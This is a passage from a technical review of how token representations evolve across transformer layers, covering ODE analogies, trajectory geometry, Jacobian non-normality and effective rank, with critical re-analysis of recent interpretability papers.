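Repeating the experiment of Cohen and colleagues on language models would require a series of models that differ only in depth. Csordás and colleagues came closest when they found that a deeper Qwen model seemed to spread the same computation over smaller steps, but they compared only one pair of models, and the other evidence is indirect.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) made measurements for a different purpose that give a rough idea of the step size. They compared the overall size of $J_l - I$, the part of a layer's Jacobian that comes from its update, with that of the whole Jacobian. In Llama 3.1 8B the ratio fell from 0.963 in early layers to 0.518 in late ones, compared with 0.032 for 32 Euler steps of $dx/dt = -x$. By this measure even the late layers take large steps, though it weights all directions equally, including those in which the stream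 rarely varies.

There is some evidence of continuity in the weights. In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) looked for the input direction that each weight matrix stretches most. In Llama 3.1 8B, this direction is similar in neighbouring layers for all matrices that read from the residual stream except the attention value matrix. For matrices that write to the stream, the leading output direction is also similar between neighbours.

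This is a weaker property than smooth weights. In a 16-layer toy network, the similarity between neighbouring layers was 0.96 for the leading direction but only 0.25 as a weighted average over all directions. The measure also ignores signs, because the sign of such a direction is arbitrary. A stack whose matrices alternate between $W$ and $-W$ would therefore get a perfect score, even though its velocity can reverse at every layer.

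Loss that falls inversely with depth does not prove that the layers approximate a differential equation. Euler's error shrinks like $1/L$, but averaging $L$ independent errors also reduces the mean squared error like $1/L$. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the loss of language models falls inversely with depth, and attributes this to layers that act like an ensemble. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) finds a similar pattern in an attention model, where the gap between one component of the loss and its floor shrinks with exponents of 0.98 to 0.99.

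### Transformers built to be continuous

A designer can also make the weights smooth by construction. Tong and colleagues did this in DiffEqFormer, which stores no separate weights for each layer. A small network takes the depth $t$, encoded as a set of sine waves, and outputs the attention and MLP weights for that depth:

$$W(t) = \mathrm{Proj}(\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Sinusoidal}(t)))$$

Attention and the MLP also act in parallel on the same input, which makes each layer a plain Euler step instead of a split one. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, DiffEqFormer reached a perplexity of 15.43, against 15.64 for a GPT-large baseline, and 9.68 against 10.17 for a Llama-style model with a billion parameters. On the smaller WikiText-103 dataset, sharing one set of weights across layers raised perplexity from 22.87 to 36.27, while DiffEqFormer reached 22.84. A model whose weights change smoothly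 with depth can therefore still model language well, at least at this scale.

Because $W(t)$ exists at every depth, Tong and colleagues could train a model with 18 steps, read off weights for 9, 12 or 24 steps, and fine-tune the result. An ordinary transformer has no weights between its layers. They also plotted the eigenvalues of the attention matrices over depth. The curves were smooth in DiffEqFormer, as its design guarantees, but had no clear pattern in ordinary transformers. A finding about one kind of model therefore needs separate evidence before it can be applied to the other.

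Converting an ordinary model into a differential equation takes further training. *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (2026) treats the update from each attention or MLP block of a pretrained model as a velocity that acts for one unit of time. This changes the result. A block that adds $-0.5h$ takes $h = 1$ to 0.5 in a single step, whereas the equation $dh/dt = -0.5h$ takes it to 0.607. The main models were trained for another 100,000 steps in their new form.

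Before the conversion, the researchers multiplied the weights of one block at a time by a constant, and the loss was usually lowest when the constant was close to 1. We would expect this from weights trained with a step size of 1, so it is not evidence of an underlying differential equation.

### What carries over to ordinary language models

The terms velocity, step size and stability apply to any residual network, and thinking about step size has been useful in training. Farid notes that several methods for stabilizing transformers amount to choosing a smaller step, either by scaling down the updates at initialization or by moving layer normalization inside the residual branch. Sander and colleagues found that dividing each update by the number of layers, $L$, barely changed the accuracy of a 101-layer ResNet, which stayed at 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and went from 77.8% to 77.9% on ImageNet. The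 division also kept very deep networks with shared weights working where the usual update rule failed. However, Cohen and colleagues cite evidence that scaling updates by $1/L$ can reduce accuracy.

The theorems about solutions do not carry over to layers so easily. If the velocity changes at a bounded rate with position, two solutions that start at different points can never reach the same point at the same time. Layers can break this rule, for example when a step of size 1 takes every starting value to 0. Sander and colleagues also found it broken in a trained network. When they trained a 300-layer ResNet on a simple function of one number, its paths were smooth and did not cross, but when they trained it on the negative of that function, the paths were jagged and crossed. In a transformer, the rule would apply to the vectors of all tokens together, so the paths of single tokens could cross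 even if the layers followed the equation exactly.

Differential equations can also be solved backwards, which would save memory in training because the computer could recompute earlier states instead of storing them. With $F = -x$ and four steps, taking the Euler steps backwards from 0.316 leads to 0.772 instead of the starting value of 1. With 32 steps, it leads to 0.969. Sander and colleagues could not train the 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet when they recovered the states of a 23-block stage this way, though the method worked in much deeper networks. Even that success would not establish that the layers follow a smooth equation, because recovery requires bounded updates scaled by $1/L$ but can work without neighbouring layers being similar.

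An error bound for an ordinary language model would have to come from its own weights, and with large steps and dissimilar layers it could be too loose to be useful. Even a good bound would not show what happens in the long run, because smaller steps describe the same unit of time more accurately without extending it. Long-run behaviour would require more layers that take steps of the same size, and an ordinary model, unlike one that repeats the same layers, has no rule for what those layers would be.

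## How does a token's representation move from layer to layer?

Researchers can measure the path of the residual stream whether or not the layers approximate a differential equation. Interpreting the measurements is harder, because a running sum looks orderly even when the vectors added to it are unrelated.

### Measures of a path

| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | $\lVert h_l \rVert$ | The length of the vector |
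| Step length, or speed | $\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert$ | The size of one update |
| Cosine between successive states | $\dfrac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l \rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1} \rVert}$ | How little the vector's direction changes |
| Turning angle, or curvature | $\arccos \dfrac{v_l \cdot v_{l+1}}{\lVert v_l \rVert\,\lVert v_{l+1} \rVert}$, with $v_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$ | How sharply the path bends between two steps |
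| Dimension of the cloud | Smallest $K$ with $\sum_{i \le K} \sigma_i^2 \ge 0.95 \sum_i \sigma_i^2$ | How many directions hold 95% of the variance |

The cloud is the set of states that many prompts produce at the same layer, and $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance along its $i$-th principal direction, with the directions ordered from largest variance to smallest.

Step length, turning angle and cosine similarity can give conflicting indications of how much a state has changed. Suppose a state moves from (3, 0) to (3, 4) and then to (6, 8). The second step is longer than the first (5 against 4), and the path turns by 37 degrees between them. But (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so the cosine between them is 1. A block that normalizes its input to a fixed length would compute on the same vector before and after the second step.

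### The path through Llama 3.1 8B

In 2025, Fernando and Guitchounts ran 1,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, through Llama 3.1 8B. They took 64 snapshots of the residual stream vector for the last token of each sample. Each of the 63 steps between snapshots is the output of one attention or MLP block. They call each of the vector's 4,096 numbers a unit.

Most units grew in magnitude with depth and tended to keep their sign. Across samples, a unit's values in successive states were correlated above 0.8 in the earliest layers and more strongly in later ones. The cosine similarity between successive states also rose with depth. Speed was roughly constant in the early layers and increased most steeply in the last third of the model. The MLP steps were longer than the attention steps.

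Fernando and Guitchounts consider the high correlations unexpected because nothing in the architecture gives a single unit a meaning of its own. But each layer adds to every unit's existing value, so the old and new values should correlate in any coordinate system. If a layer adds an independent number with 56% of the old value's variance, the correlation is still 0.8.

Accumulation also raises the cosine. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length $s$ perpendicular to all the earlier ones, starting from zero. The norm after $l$ layers is $s\sqrt{l}$, and

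$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \frac{l s^2}{s\sqrt{l}\; s\sqrt{l+1}} = \sqrt{\frac{l}{l+1}}$$

If each layer adds a vector of the same length, at right angles to all the earlier ones, the cosine similarity between a token's representation before and after the next addition rises from 0.71 after one step to 0.95 after nine. The path appears to settle because the sum has grown long compared with the next addition.

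*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) cites Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024), who found an almost perfectly linear relationship between the representations at adjacent layers of real models. The relationship weakened substantially when they removed the part that the residual connection carries forward. Untrained networks can look more orderly than trained ones. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) reports cosines above 0.92 at every layer of randomly initialized models, compared with about 0.35 to 0.85 in trained GPT-2 Small.

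Norm growth follows from the same addition:

$$\lVert h + f \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\,h \cdot f + \lVert f \rVert^2$$

An update perpendicular to the stream always lengthens it, and only an update that opposes the stream strongly enough can shorten it. Csordás and colleagues found that updates switch from partly opposing the stream to partly aligning with it near the middle of the network, so updates in the second half should lengthen the stream more than perpendicular updates of the same size would. Jaca and colleagues say that normalization keeps trajectories bounded, which in a pre-LayerNorm model is true only of the copy of the stream that enters each block.

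Perpendicular steps of equal length do not explain why speed rises in the last third. This rise is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' observation that late updates are small relative to the stream. A perpendicular step of length 2 turns a vector of length 4 by 27 degrees, while one of length 10 turns a vector of length 100 by 6 degrees, so the longer step changes the next block's normalized input much less.

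Mutual information measures how much one value reveals about another, including through nonlinear relationships. Fernando and Guitchounts found that mutual information between successive states fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose, and suggest that the model reorganizes its representation there. But for two jointly normal variables, mutual information rises with correlation, from 0.51 nats at a correlation of 0.8 to 0.83 at 0.9. The formula in their paper may explain the discrepancy, because it adds up probability densities over a grid without multiplying by the area of each grid cell. If the grid widens with the data, doubling all activations cuts that sum to a quarter while the true mutual information stays the same, so growing activations alone could cause the drop.

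### Do single units rotate?

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's activation against its rate of change over depth. They measured the direction of travel $\theta_l$ in this plane and added up its changes:

$$R = \frac{1}{2\pi} \sum_l (\theta_{l+1} - \theta_l)$$

The average unit made 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the order of the states. The loops often spiralled outwards, so the researchers compare them to unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating paths that nearby trajectories move away from.

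However, plotting a quantity against its own rate of change produces rotations from almost any fluctuation. While the activation rises, its rate of change is positive, so the point moves right in the upper half of the plane. While it falls, the point moves left in the lower half, so even a unit that drifts up and down at random circles clockwise.

Purely random steps would produce about 11 rotations, nearly the reported number. This calculation assumes that the 63 steps are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean zero, and that the rate of change is half the difference between the two neighbouring values. The horizontal direction of travel then reverses at half of the 62 changes of angle. Each reversal counts as half a turn, and about 85% of reversals are clockwise and 15% anticlockwise. The average is therefore $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.854 - 0.146) = 0.177$ of a clockwise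 turn per change, or about 11 rotations over all 62 changes.

The shuffle control doesn't rule this out. A result near zero suggests that the researchers shuffled the activations together with rates of change they had already calculated. Every order is then as likely as its reverse, so the turns cancel on average. Recalculating the rates after shuffling would have produced clockwise rotations again.

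The alternation between attention and MLP steps could still contribute, but counting rotations can't show whether it does. If the two kinds of step are random and differ only in length, the expected number of rotations is between about 8 and 11. Recording the state once per layer would be a better test. An orbit that takes six sublayers, or three layers, would still give about 10 rotations, while random steps would give only about 5.

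In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) reports an oscillation and suggests that attention and MLP blocks counteract each other. He measured how the final-layer representation changes from one generated token to the next. In Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the cosine between successive changes was about -0.4 across law, science, code and mathematics. But each change involves a full pass through the model, so the measurement cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of block.

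A cosine near -0.4 between successive steps can also arise without opposing blocks, because the two steps share their middle state, which is added in the first and subtracted in the second. If the states were independent draws around a common average, the cosine would be about -0.5.

### Many paths at once

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, looked for regularities across thousands of trajectories. They cut Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token chunks and followed each chunk's last token through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium, which represents a token as a vector of 1,024 numbers. They later extended the analysis to Llama and Mistral models with up to 7 billion parameters.

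The trajectories formed a tight bundle around a common average path. To find how many dimensions mattered, Sarfati and colleagues kept only the trajectories' $K$ leading directions after every layer and measured how much the model's prediction changed. With 256 directions, a quarter of the total, the divergence from the original prediction was about 10% of the divergence between unrelated predictions. The leading directions rotate slightly from layer to layer, so the trajectories follow a curved band of about 256 dimensions, which extends into the full space over all 24 layers.

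They then approximated the movement by an average linear map plus a random term, which in its simplest form is

$$x(t+1) = A_t\,x(t) + w_t$$

Here $t$ is the layer, $A_t$ is a matrix and $w_t$ is a random term. The parameters come from the statistics of the whole ensemble. The continuous version of the model describes diffusion with a linear drift, like particles that a current carries along while they spread at random. GPT-2 computes its states without randomness, so the random term stands for everything that the average map leaves out, such as the influence of the other 49 tokens in each chunk. The equation therefore summarizes how a population of states moves, but does not explain why one prompt leads to a particular next word.

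If each layer added a fixed vector to every state, the states would move along a common path without getting any closer together, so a tight bundle of trajectories is not evidence of an attractor.

A later paper, *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026), follows the whole vocabulary through the layers with the same kind of equation, known as a Langevin equation, but concludes that the drift is nonlinear. The tokens also don't simply follow the slope of their own density, as they would if each one moved towards or away from crowded regions. Some properties persist across depth in both models studied, including how closely a token's vector aligns with the average direction and how crowded its surroundings are. A linear equation can still approximate the movement of an ensemble, but individual tokens don't follow it.

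### Does the shape of a path depend on the text?

Pandey and Singh averaged the vectors of all tokens in a prompt and followed this average through the layers of GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Across the models, the average turning angle was 41 to 48 degrees for multi-step reasoning and 15 to 18 degrees for small variations in wording. In untrained models, these kinds of prompt differed by less than 3 degrees.

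The results from untrained models show that the architecture and the input text alone do not produce the effect. Harder reasoning still may not be the cause of the sharper turns, because the prompts could also differ in length, vocabulary or sentence structure, and training might make a model sensitive to any of these. The experiment used only 30 prompts of each kind. Its numbers also need independent confirmation, because one figure's caption attributes a ratio in it to "mock data".

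To measure whether related prompts move closer together, Pandey and Singh subtracted the average distance within a category, such as animals, from the average distance to prompts outside it. The difference peaked at 0.41 to 0.58 in the middle-to-late layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 when they assigned the category labels at random. They interpret this as convergence into "attractor basins". But the difference can rise even while the members of a category move apart. For example, if distances within the category grow from 0.5 to 0.7 and distances to other prompts grow from 0.5 to 1.2, the difference rises from 0 to 0.5.

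*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) compares real trajectories with 1,000 synthetic ones per word, built from random unit vectors. The real ones scored markedly higher on its measures of curvature, which the paper offers as exploratory evidence that the embedding space itself is curved. The comparison makes random steps an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish that the space is curved, because trained layers can also produce a bent path in flat space by moving representations more in some directions than others.

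### How many distinct states does a model pass through?

Gahtan and colleagues propose a single number for how much the residual stream changes over the whole depth. They compare layers by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of texts. It is 1 if the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale. The effective depth of a model with $L$ layers is one divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, counting each layer's similarity to itself:

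$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(i,j)}$$

If all layers have the same arrangement, the effective depth is 1, and if no two layers have anything in common, it is $L$.

A residual stream cannot normally get close to $L$. Suppose each layer's update has the same covariance across texts and no correlation with the other updates. After $i$ layers, the covariance of the stream is then $i$ times that of a single update, and the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$ works out as $i/j$ for $i < j$. Averaging over all pairs gives

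$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

That value is 1.94 for 32 layers and stays below 2 for any number of layers, so even completely different updates produce states that look highly redundant.

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen language models on 10,000 educational web passages. Fifteen fell below this reference, including Llama 3.1 8B at 1.47 (24% below) and OLMo-2 7B at 1.15 (41% below). Only Gemma 3 12B exceeded it, at 2.30.

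To explain the shortfall, they built references that match each model more closely. Matching the sizes of the updates and the part of the initial state that persists did not explain it. When they also matched the measured similarities between updates, the predicted effective depth was lower than the observed one in all sixteen models. The shortfall therefore mostly reflects updates that resemble each other, though the real states are more varied than average similarities alone would predict.

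A model with an effective depth of 1.47 may still rely on more than one or two layers. Untrained versions of the same architectures also have low effective depths, and training raises the value from about 1.1 to 1.47 in Llama 3.1 8B but lowers it from about 1.5 to 1.09 in Qwen3.5 4B. In OLMo-2 13B, a gap of about 40% existed at initialization and remained through 5 trillion tokens of training. CKA is also unaffected by pure rotations. If every layer rotated all the states by 90 degrees in the same way, the cosine between successive states would be zero, but the effective depth would be 1.

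Within the Qwen3.5 family, models with a lower ratio of effective depth to number of layers tend to have higher benchmark scores. This correlation may only reflect size, because the larger models often have more layers and the ratio tends to fall as layers are added. Gahtan and colleagues advise against using effective depth as a measure of capability.

### The choice of coordinates

A few very large values can dominate any of these measures. If one unit's standard deviation is 316 times that of each of the other 4,095, that unit accounts for 96% of the total variance, and the cloud has a dimension of 1 by the 95% criterion. The first position in a text causes a similar problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, its norm reaches about 310 times that of other positions, so it can outweigh hundreds of ordinary tokens in an average over the text.

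Gahtan and colleagues tested how much these outliers matter by correcting for them in different ways. When they replaced the average with the vector of the token after the initial marker, Llama's gap to the reference widened from 24% to 41%. They also tried giving every token vector the same length and removing the leading principal component. After either of these two corrections, all sixteen models were below the reference. Gemma 3 12B fell below it under every correction. The general finding is therefore robust, but comparisons between individual models depend on how researchers handle the outliers.

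The embedding and unembedding matrices need not represent a token in the same way. If a layer converts a token from its input form to its output form, the state moves and the logit lens changes its prediction, even though the state still represents the same token. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026) warn in *SemRF* that apparent computation may then be a drift in the measurement.

Their remedy is to choose a fixed set of reference tokens and measure every layer against them. If the matrix $E$ contains the input vectors of these tokens and $U$ the vectors used to read them out, the mismatch is

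$$\varepsilon = \lVert U^{\top}E - I \rVert$$

When the mismatch $\varepsilon$ is zero, a state that mixes the input vectors reads out as exactly that mixture. Sharing one matrix between input and output doesn't guarantee this. If two tokens have vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3 between them, a state equal to the first token's vector also scores 0.3 for the second token, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.3.

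The readout is linear, so a stationary state never appears to move. If a step stays within the span of the reference tokens, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of the true step (5% if $\varepsilon = 0.05$). The bound doesn't cover movement outside that span, so Gu and colleagues also require each state to lie mostly within it. A few reference tokens may therefore give clean coordinates for one choice between words but miss most of what the layers do.

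Even with consistent coordinates, the distance a representation moves is an incomplete measure of its effect on the model's output, because the output is more sensitive to movement in some directions than in others. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measure how the final loss changes when they alter an intermediate state and run it through the remaining layers. They find that near successful trajectories, only a small set of directions matters for the output. A short step in one of these directions can change the prediction considerably, even when a much longer step in another direction would barely affect it.

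## What happens to a disturbance as it passes through the layers?

Later layers can amplify a disturbance, shrink it or change its direction, which determines how much of it reaches the output. If the disturbance is small enough, every layer responds almost linearly, and the layers' Jacobians closely approximate the result. For larger disturbances, researchers have to run the model with the disturbance added and measure the effect.

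### Growth when every eigenvalue is below one

Each layer multiplies a small change by its own Jacobian, so after $K$ layers an initial change $\delta_0$ has become

$$\delta_K \approx J_{K-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\,\delta_0$$

Unlike eigenvalues, singular values show how much a matrix stretches vectors even if it also turns them, and the largest one is the greatest stretch of any vector. For a normal matrix, whose eigenvectors are perpendicular, the singular values are simply the sizes of the eigenvalues. For a non-normal matrix the two can be very different, as in

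$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

$M$ can lengthen a disturbance even though both its eigenvalues are 0.5. It takes the vector (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), which has length 2.06. Applying $M$ again gives (2, 0.25), with length 2.02, and the next two applications give lengths of 1.51 and 1.00. The vector grows at first because $M$ adds twice the second component to the first. The second component halves with each application, so this contribution fades and the vector shrinks. A single application can multiply a vector's length by at most 2.12, the largest singular value of $M$.

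The finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which Farid uses for depth, is the average logarithmic growth per layer of the disturbance that grows most:

$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\,\ln \sigma_{\max}(J_{K-1}\cdots J_0)$$

A positive value means that some disturbance is longer after $K$ layers than at the start. If every layer has the Jacobian $M$, the exponent depends heavily on the number of layers:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 32 | Infinitely many |
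|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.75 | 0.35 | -0.09 | -0.54 | -0.69 |

If every layer applied the same matrix, its eigenvalues would determine only the long-run growth rate of a disturbance, and 32 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 8B, can be too few for the disturbance to settle into that rate. In a real transformer the matrices differ from layer to layer, which makes the eigenvalues of single layers even less informative. A disturbance can keep growing as it passes through different matrices, even if each one, applied repeatedly, would shrink it to zero.

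Researchers first studied this growth in networks with random weights. As Farid recounts, Poole and colleagues found in 2016 that small differences between inputs either shrink or grow with depth, depending on the variance of the weights. Multiplying a difference by 1.1 at each layer makes it 21 times larger after 32 layers, while multiplying it by 0.9 reduces it to 3% of its original size. Very deep networks can therefore be trained only near the transition between shrinking and growing differences.

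To see what training changes, Farid measured checkpoints of two small language models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12, on eight prompts of 16 tokens. He subtracted the stream's own growth from each layer's exponent, because a disturbance that doubles while the stream also doubles is no larger in relative terms. On this measure, the average layer of Pythia-70M stretched its most sensitive direction about twofold before training and about tenfold after. Pythia-160M changed similarly.

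The whole stack became only moderately more sensitive. The largest factor by which it stretched a disturbance, this time without correcting for the stream's growth, rose from about 200 to about 1,000 in both models. If each layer had amplified exactly what the previous one amplified most, the layers' stretches would have multiplied to a far larger number.

### The Jacobians of three language models

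Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of each of 1,000 WikiText-2 passages. As a null model, they also analysed OLMo at step 0 of training, when its weights are still random. Any property it already has at that point comes from the architecture rather than training.

A large limitation of the method is that each layer received only the last token's vector. With only one token to attend to, attention always puts its full weight on that token. The Jacobians therefore leave out the influence of context and any change in where the model attends. The MLP block also receives a different vector from the one in the real run.

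About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which Fernando and Guitchounts interpret as rotation at every depth. But a random matrix with no structure would have about the same share. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub showed in 1994 that a large real $n \times n$ matrix with independent normal entries has about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ real eigenvalues on average. For Llama's width of 4,096 that is 51, so 98.8% are complex. A complex eigenvalue can also involve very little rotation. For example, 1 + 0.01i corresponds to a rotation of about half a degree.

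The degree of non-normality is more informative. Fernando and Guitchounts measure it by the Henrici departure,

$$\delta(J) = \frac{\sqrt{\lVert J\rVert_F^2 - \sum_i |\lambda_i|^2}}{\lVert J\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. It is 0 for a normal matrix, about 0.71 for a large random one and 0.94 for $M$. In Llama it falls from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones, so the early layers are more non-normal than a random matrix. The paper calls these layers "rotation-dominated", but a pure rotation is a normal matrix with a departure of 0. The early layers are closer to $M$, which moves content from one direction into another.

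A second measure, self-alignment, compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions it maps them to. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix and would be about 0.016 by chance in Llama and OLMo.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
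| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The late layers are already almost symmetric in the untrained model. The architecture accounts for their high symmetry, while training lowers symmetry in the early and middle layers, as stated in the body of the paper. These results don't support the abstract's description of the rise from early to late layers as learned rather than architectural.

The symmetry of the late layers comes from the identity matrix in $J_l = I + R_l$, where $R_l$ is the Jacobian of the update. Without the identity, Llama's self-alignment stays below about 0.20 at every depth, so the late updates are not themselves symmetric. The identity has more effect in the late layers because the updates there are smaller relative to what the residual connection carries forward.

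### How many directions survive all the layers?

Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers. To count the directions that carry most of the stretching, they used the effective rank:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

In Llama, the effective rank is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers. In Gemma, it is 5.9 over 42 layers. It is about 326 in untrained OLMo and 42 in trained OLMo, so training reduces it about eightfold. The paper reports a drop of two orders of magnitude, which fits only a comparison with the last untrained layer alone. The true drop may be more than eightfold because the calculation kept only 512 directions of the product, which could have underestimated the untrained value.

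A low effective rank means that a few directions dominate the response to small random disturbances. Mudarisov and colleagues similarly found that few directions near successful trajectories matter for the output. But if a stack of layers stretched one direction a hundredfold and passed the other 4,095 on unchanged, its effective rank would be about 20, although no direction would have been lost. The effective rank therefore can't establish Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusions that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end and that this limits how many independent features one pass can carry.

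To test whether non-normality causes the low rank, Fernando and Guitchounts split each layer's average Jacobian by a Schur decomposition, which separates the eigenvalues from a part that is zero only in normal matrices. $M$ is already in this form: the two entries of 0.5 are its eigenvalues, and the 2 is the non-normal part. Setting the 2 to zero leaves a matrix that halves everything and raises the effective rank from 1.02 to 2. They did the same to every layer and multiplied the results:

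| Model | Non-normal part removed | As trained | Non-normal part doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The size of the non-normal part isn't enough to produce the bottleneck. Replacing that part with random numbers of the same overall size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. Keeping the non-normal part but placing it in a random coordinate system gave an effective rank of 16.5 in Llama, which preserves much of the bottleneck, and 305 in OLMo, which removes most of it. Removing the non-normal part from the updates alone gave similar results to the original removal, so the residual connection is not the cause.

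The abstract's phrase "largely dissolved" fits OLMo, whose value returns almost to that of the untrained model. It fits Llama less well, because 45 is still a small fraction of 4,096 and there is no untrained model for comparison. The experiment altered only matrices, and nobody ran a language model with the altered layers, so the claim that non-normality is central to the model's computation remains untested.

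The same study grouped units (single coordinates of the stream) by how strongly their activations correlate across texts. In trained OLMo, layers tended to amplify disturbances to units that link several groups. The effect was significant in 24 of 32 layers, compared with 14 at an earlier checkpoint and none before training. It was moderate, about a quarter of a standard deviation in the median layer. The effect also appeared in 16 layers of Llama, but in only 4 of Gemma's 42 layers, while 13 showed the opposite effect.

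### Do neighbouring layers amplify the same directions?

Three studies appear to disagree about whether training aligns the layers with one another. In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) found that different layers of trained models tend to stretch the same input directions and send the results to the same output directions. Untrained models lack this coupling, which is strongest between adjacent layers and increases throughout the training of Pythia 6.9B and 12B. Fernando and Guitchounts found alignment near chance in Llama, and Farid reports that alignment falls with training.

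They measured different things:

| Study | Jacobian | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Aubry and colleagues | Update only, with the full prompt | One layer's input directions with another's input directions, and outputs with outputs |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Whole layer, also update only, with a single token | One layer's output directions with the next layer's input directions |
| Farid | Whole layer, all 16 tokens together | Stretch of the whole stack with the stretches of its layers |

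All three results can hold at once. Suppose every layer adds ten times the second component of the state to the first:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every layer's update reads from one direction and writes to another, and both directions are the same at every depth, so the coupling is perfect. But no layer reads from the direction the previous layer wrote to, so the alignment from output to input is zero. Six such layers stretch a vector at most 60-fold, compared with about a million-fold if each layer had amplified the previous layer's output.

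Farid's measure is the logarithm of the whole stack's stretch divided by the sum of the logarithms for the single layers:

$$\kappa = \frac{\ln \sigma_{\max}(J_{L-1}\cdots J_0)}{\sum_l \ln \sigma_{\max}(J_l)}$$

Training roughly halved $\kappa$ in both models. Pythia-70M started at 0.67 and ended at 0.36, while Pythia-160M started at 0.52 and ended at 0.22. Farid interprets this as a loss of alignment, but $\kappa$ can fall even when alignment stays the same. If the entry of 10 in the example were 1, $\kappa$ over six layers would be 0.63 instead of 0.30, although every direction would be the same. Since training made the layers stretch more, the fall in $\kappa$ doesn't show that their directions became less aligned.

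Fernando and Guitchounts measured how closely the output directions of one layer align with the input directions of the next. This alignment was at the chance level of 0.016 in Llama and rose to twice that in OLMo during training. For OLMo's updates alone, it reached 0.060 on average, and between 0.09 and 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. Training thus partly aligned neighbouring layers in OLMo, but Llama had no comparable peak.

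Aubry and colleagues also report that coupling correlates with benchmark scores across their models, with an $R^2$ of 0.80. Their score may contribute to this by construction. It takes the $K$ largest stretches $s_i$ of one layer's update, arranged in a diagonal matrix $S$, and compares them with the stretches $C$ along another layer's directions:

$$c = 1 - \frac{\lVert C - S\rVert_F}{\sum_{i \le K} s_i}$$

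If the directions are unrelated, $C$ is close to zero, and with $K$ equal stretches the coupling score is $1 - 1/\sqrt{K}$. Aubry and colleagues set $K$ to a tenth of the model's width, so unrelated directions would score about 0.95 at a width of 4,096 and 0.89 at a width of 768. Wider models, which tend to do better on benchmarks, would therefore get higher coupling scores even if their directions were unrelated. Width can't fully explain the link between coupling and benchmark performance, though, because coupling predicted benchmark scores better than width did. Plots of $C$ also provide evidence of coupling that doesn't depend on this score, since they have a clear diagonal in trained models and none in untrained ones.

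Aubry and colleagues use coupling to derive a simple model in which a state grows by the same factor at every layer. They find roughly exponential growth in most of the transformers they study. However, the derivation also assumes that each update writes to the directions it reads from. Fernando and Guitchounts find that updates have low self-alignment, which counts against that assumption in Llama, at least for single tokens.

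### What does it mean for a layer to be locally linear?

The derivation also replaces each layer's update with the update's Jacobian times the state. This works for a linear layer but generally not for a transformer block. A pre-LayerNorm block normalizes its input, so lengthening the state barely affects the update. The Jacobian times the state is therefore almost zero even when the update is large.

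A matrix that reproduces a block's output is different from one that predicts how the output changes. Take a gate that multiplies a number by itself, $f(h) = h \cdot h$. At $h = 3$ the output is 9. Freezing one factor at 3 gives the linear rule $3h$, which reproduces that output exactly. The derivative at $h = 3$ is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18 instead of 9. If $h$ rises to 3.1, the output rises by 0.61. The derivative predicts a rise of 0.60, and the frozen rule predicts only 0.30.

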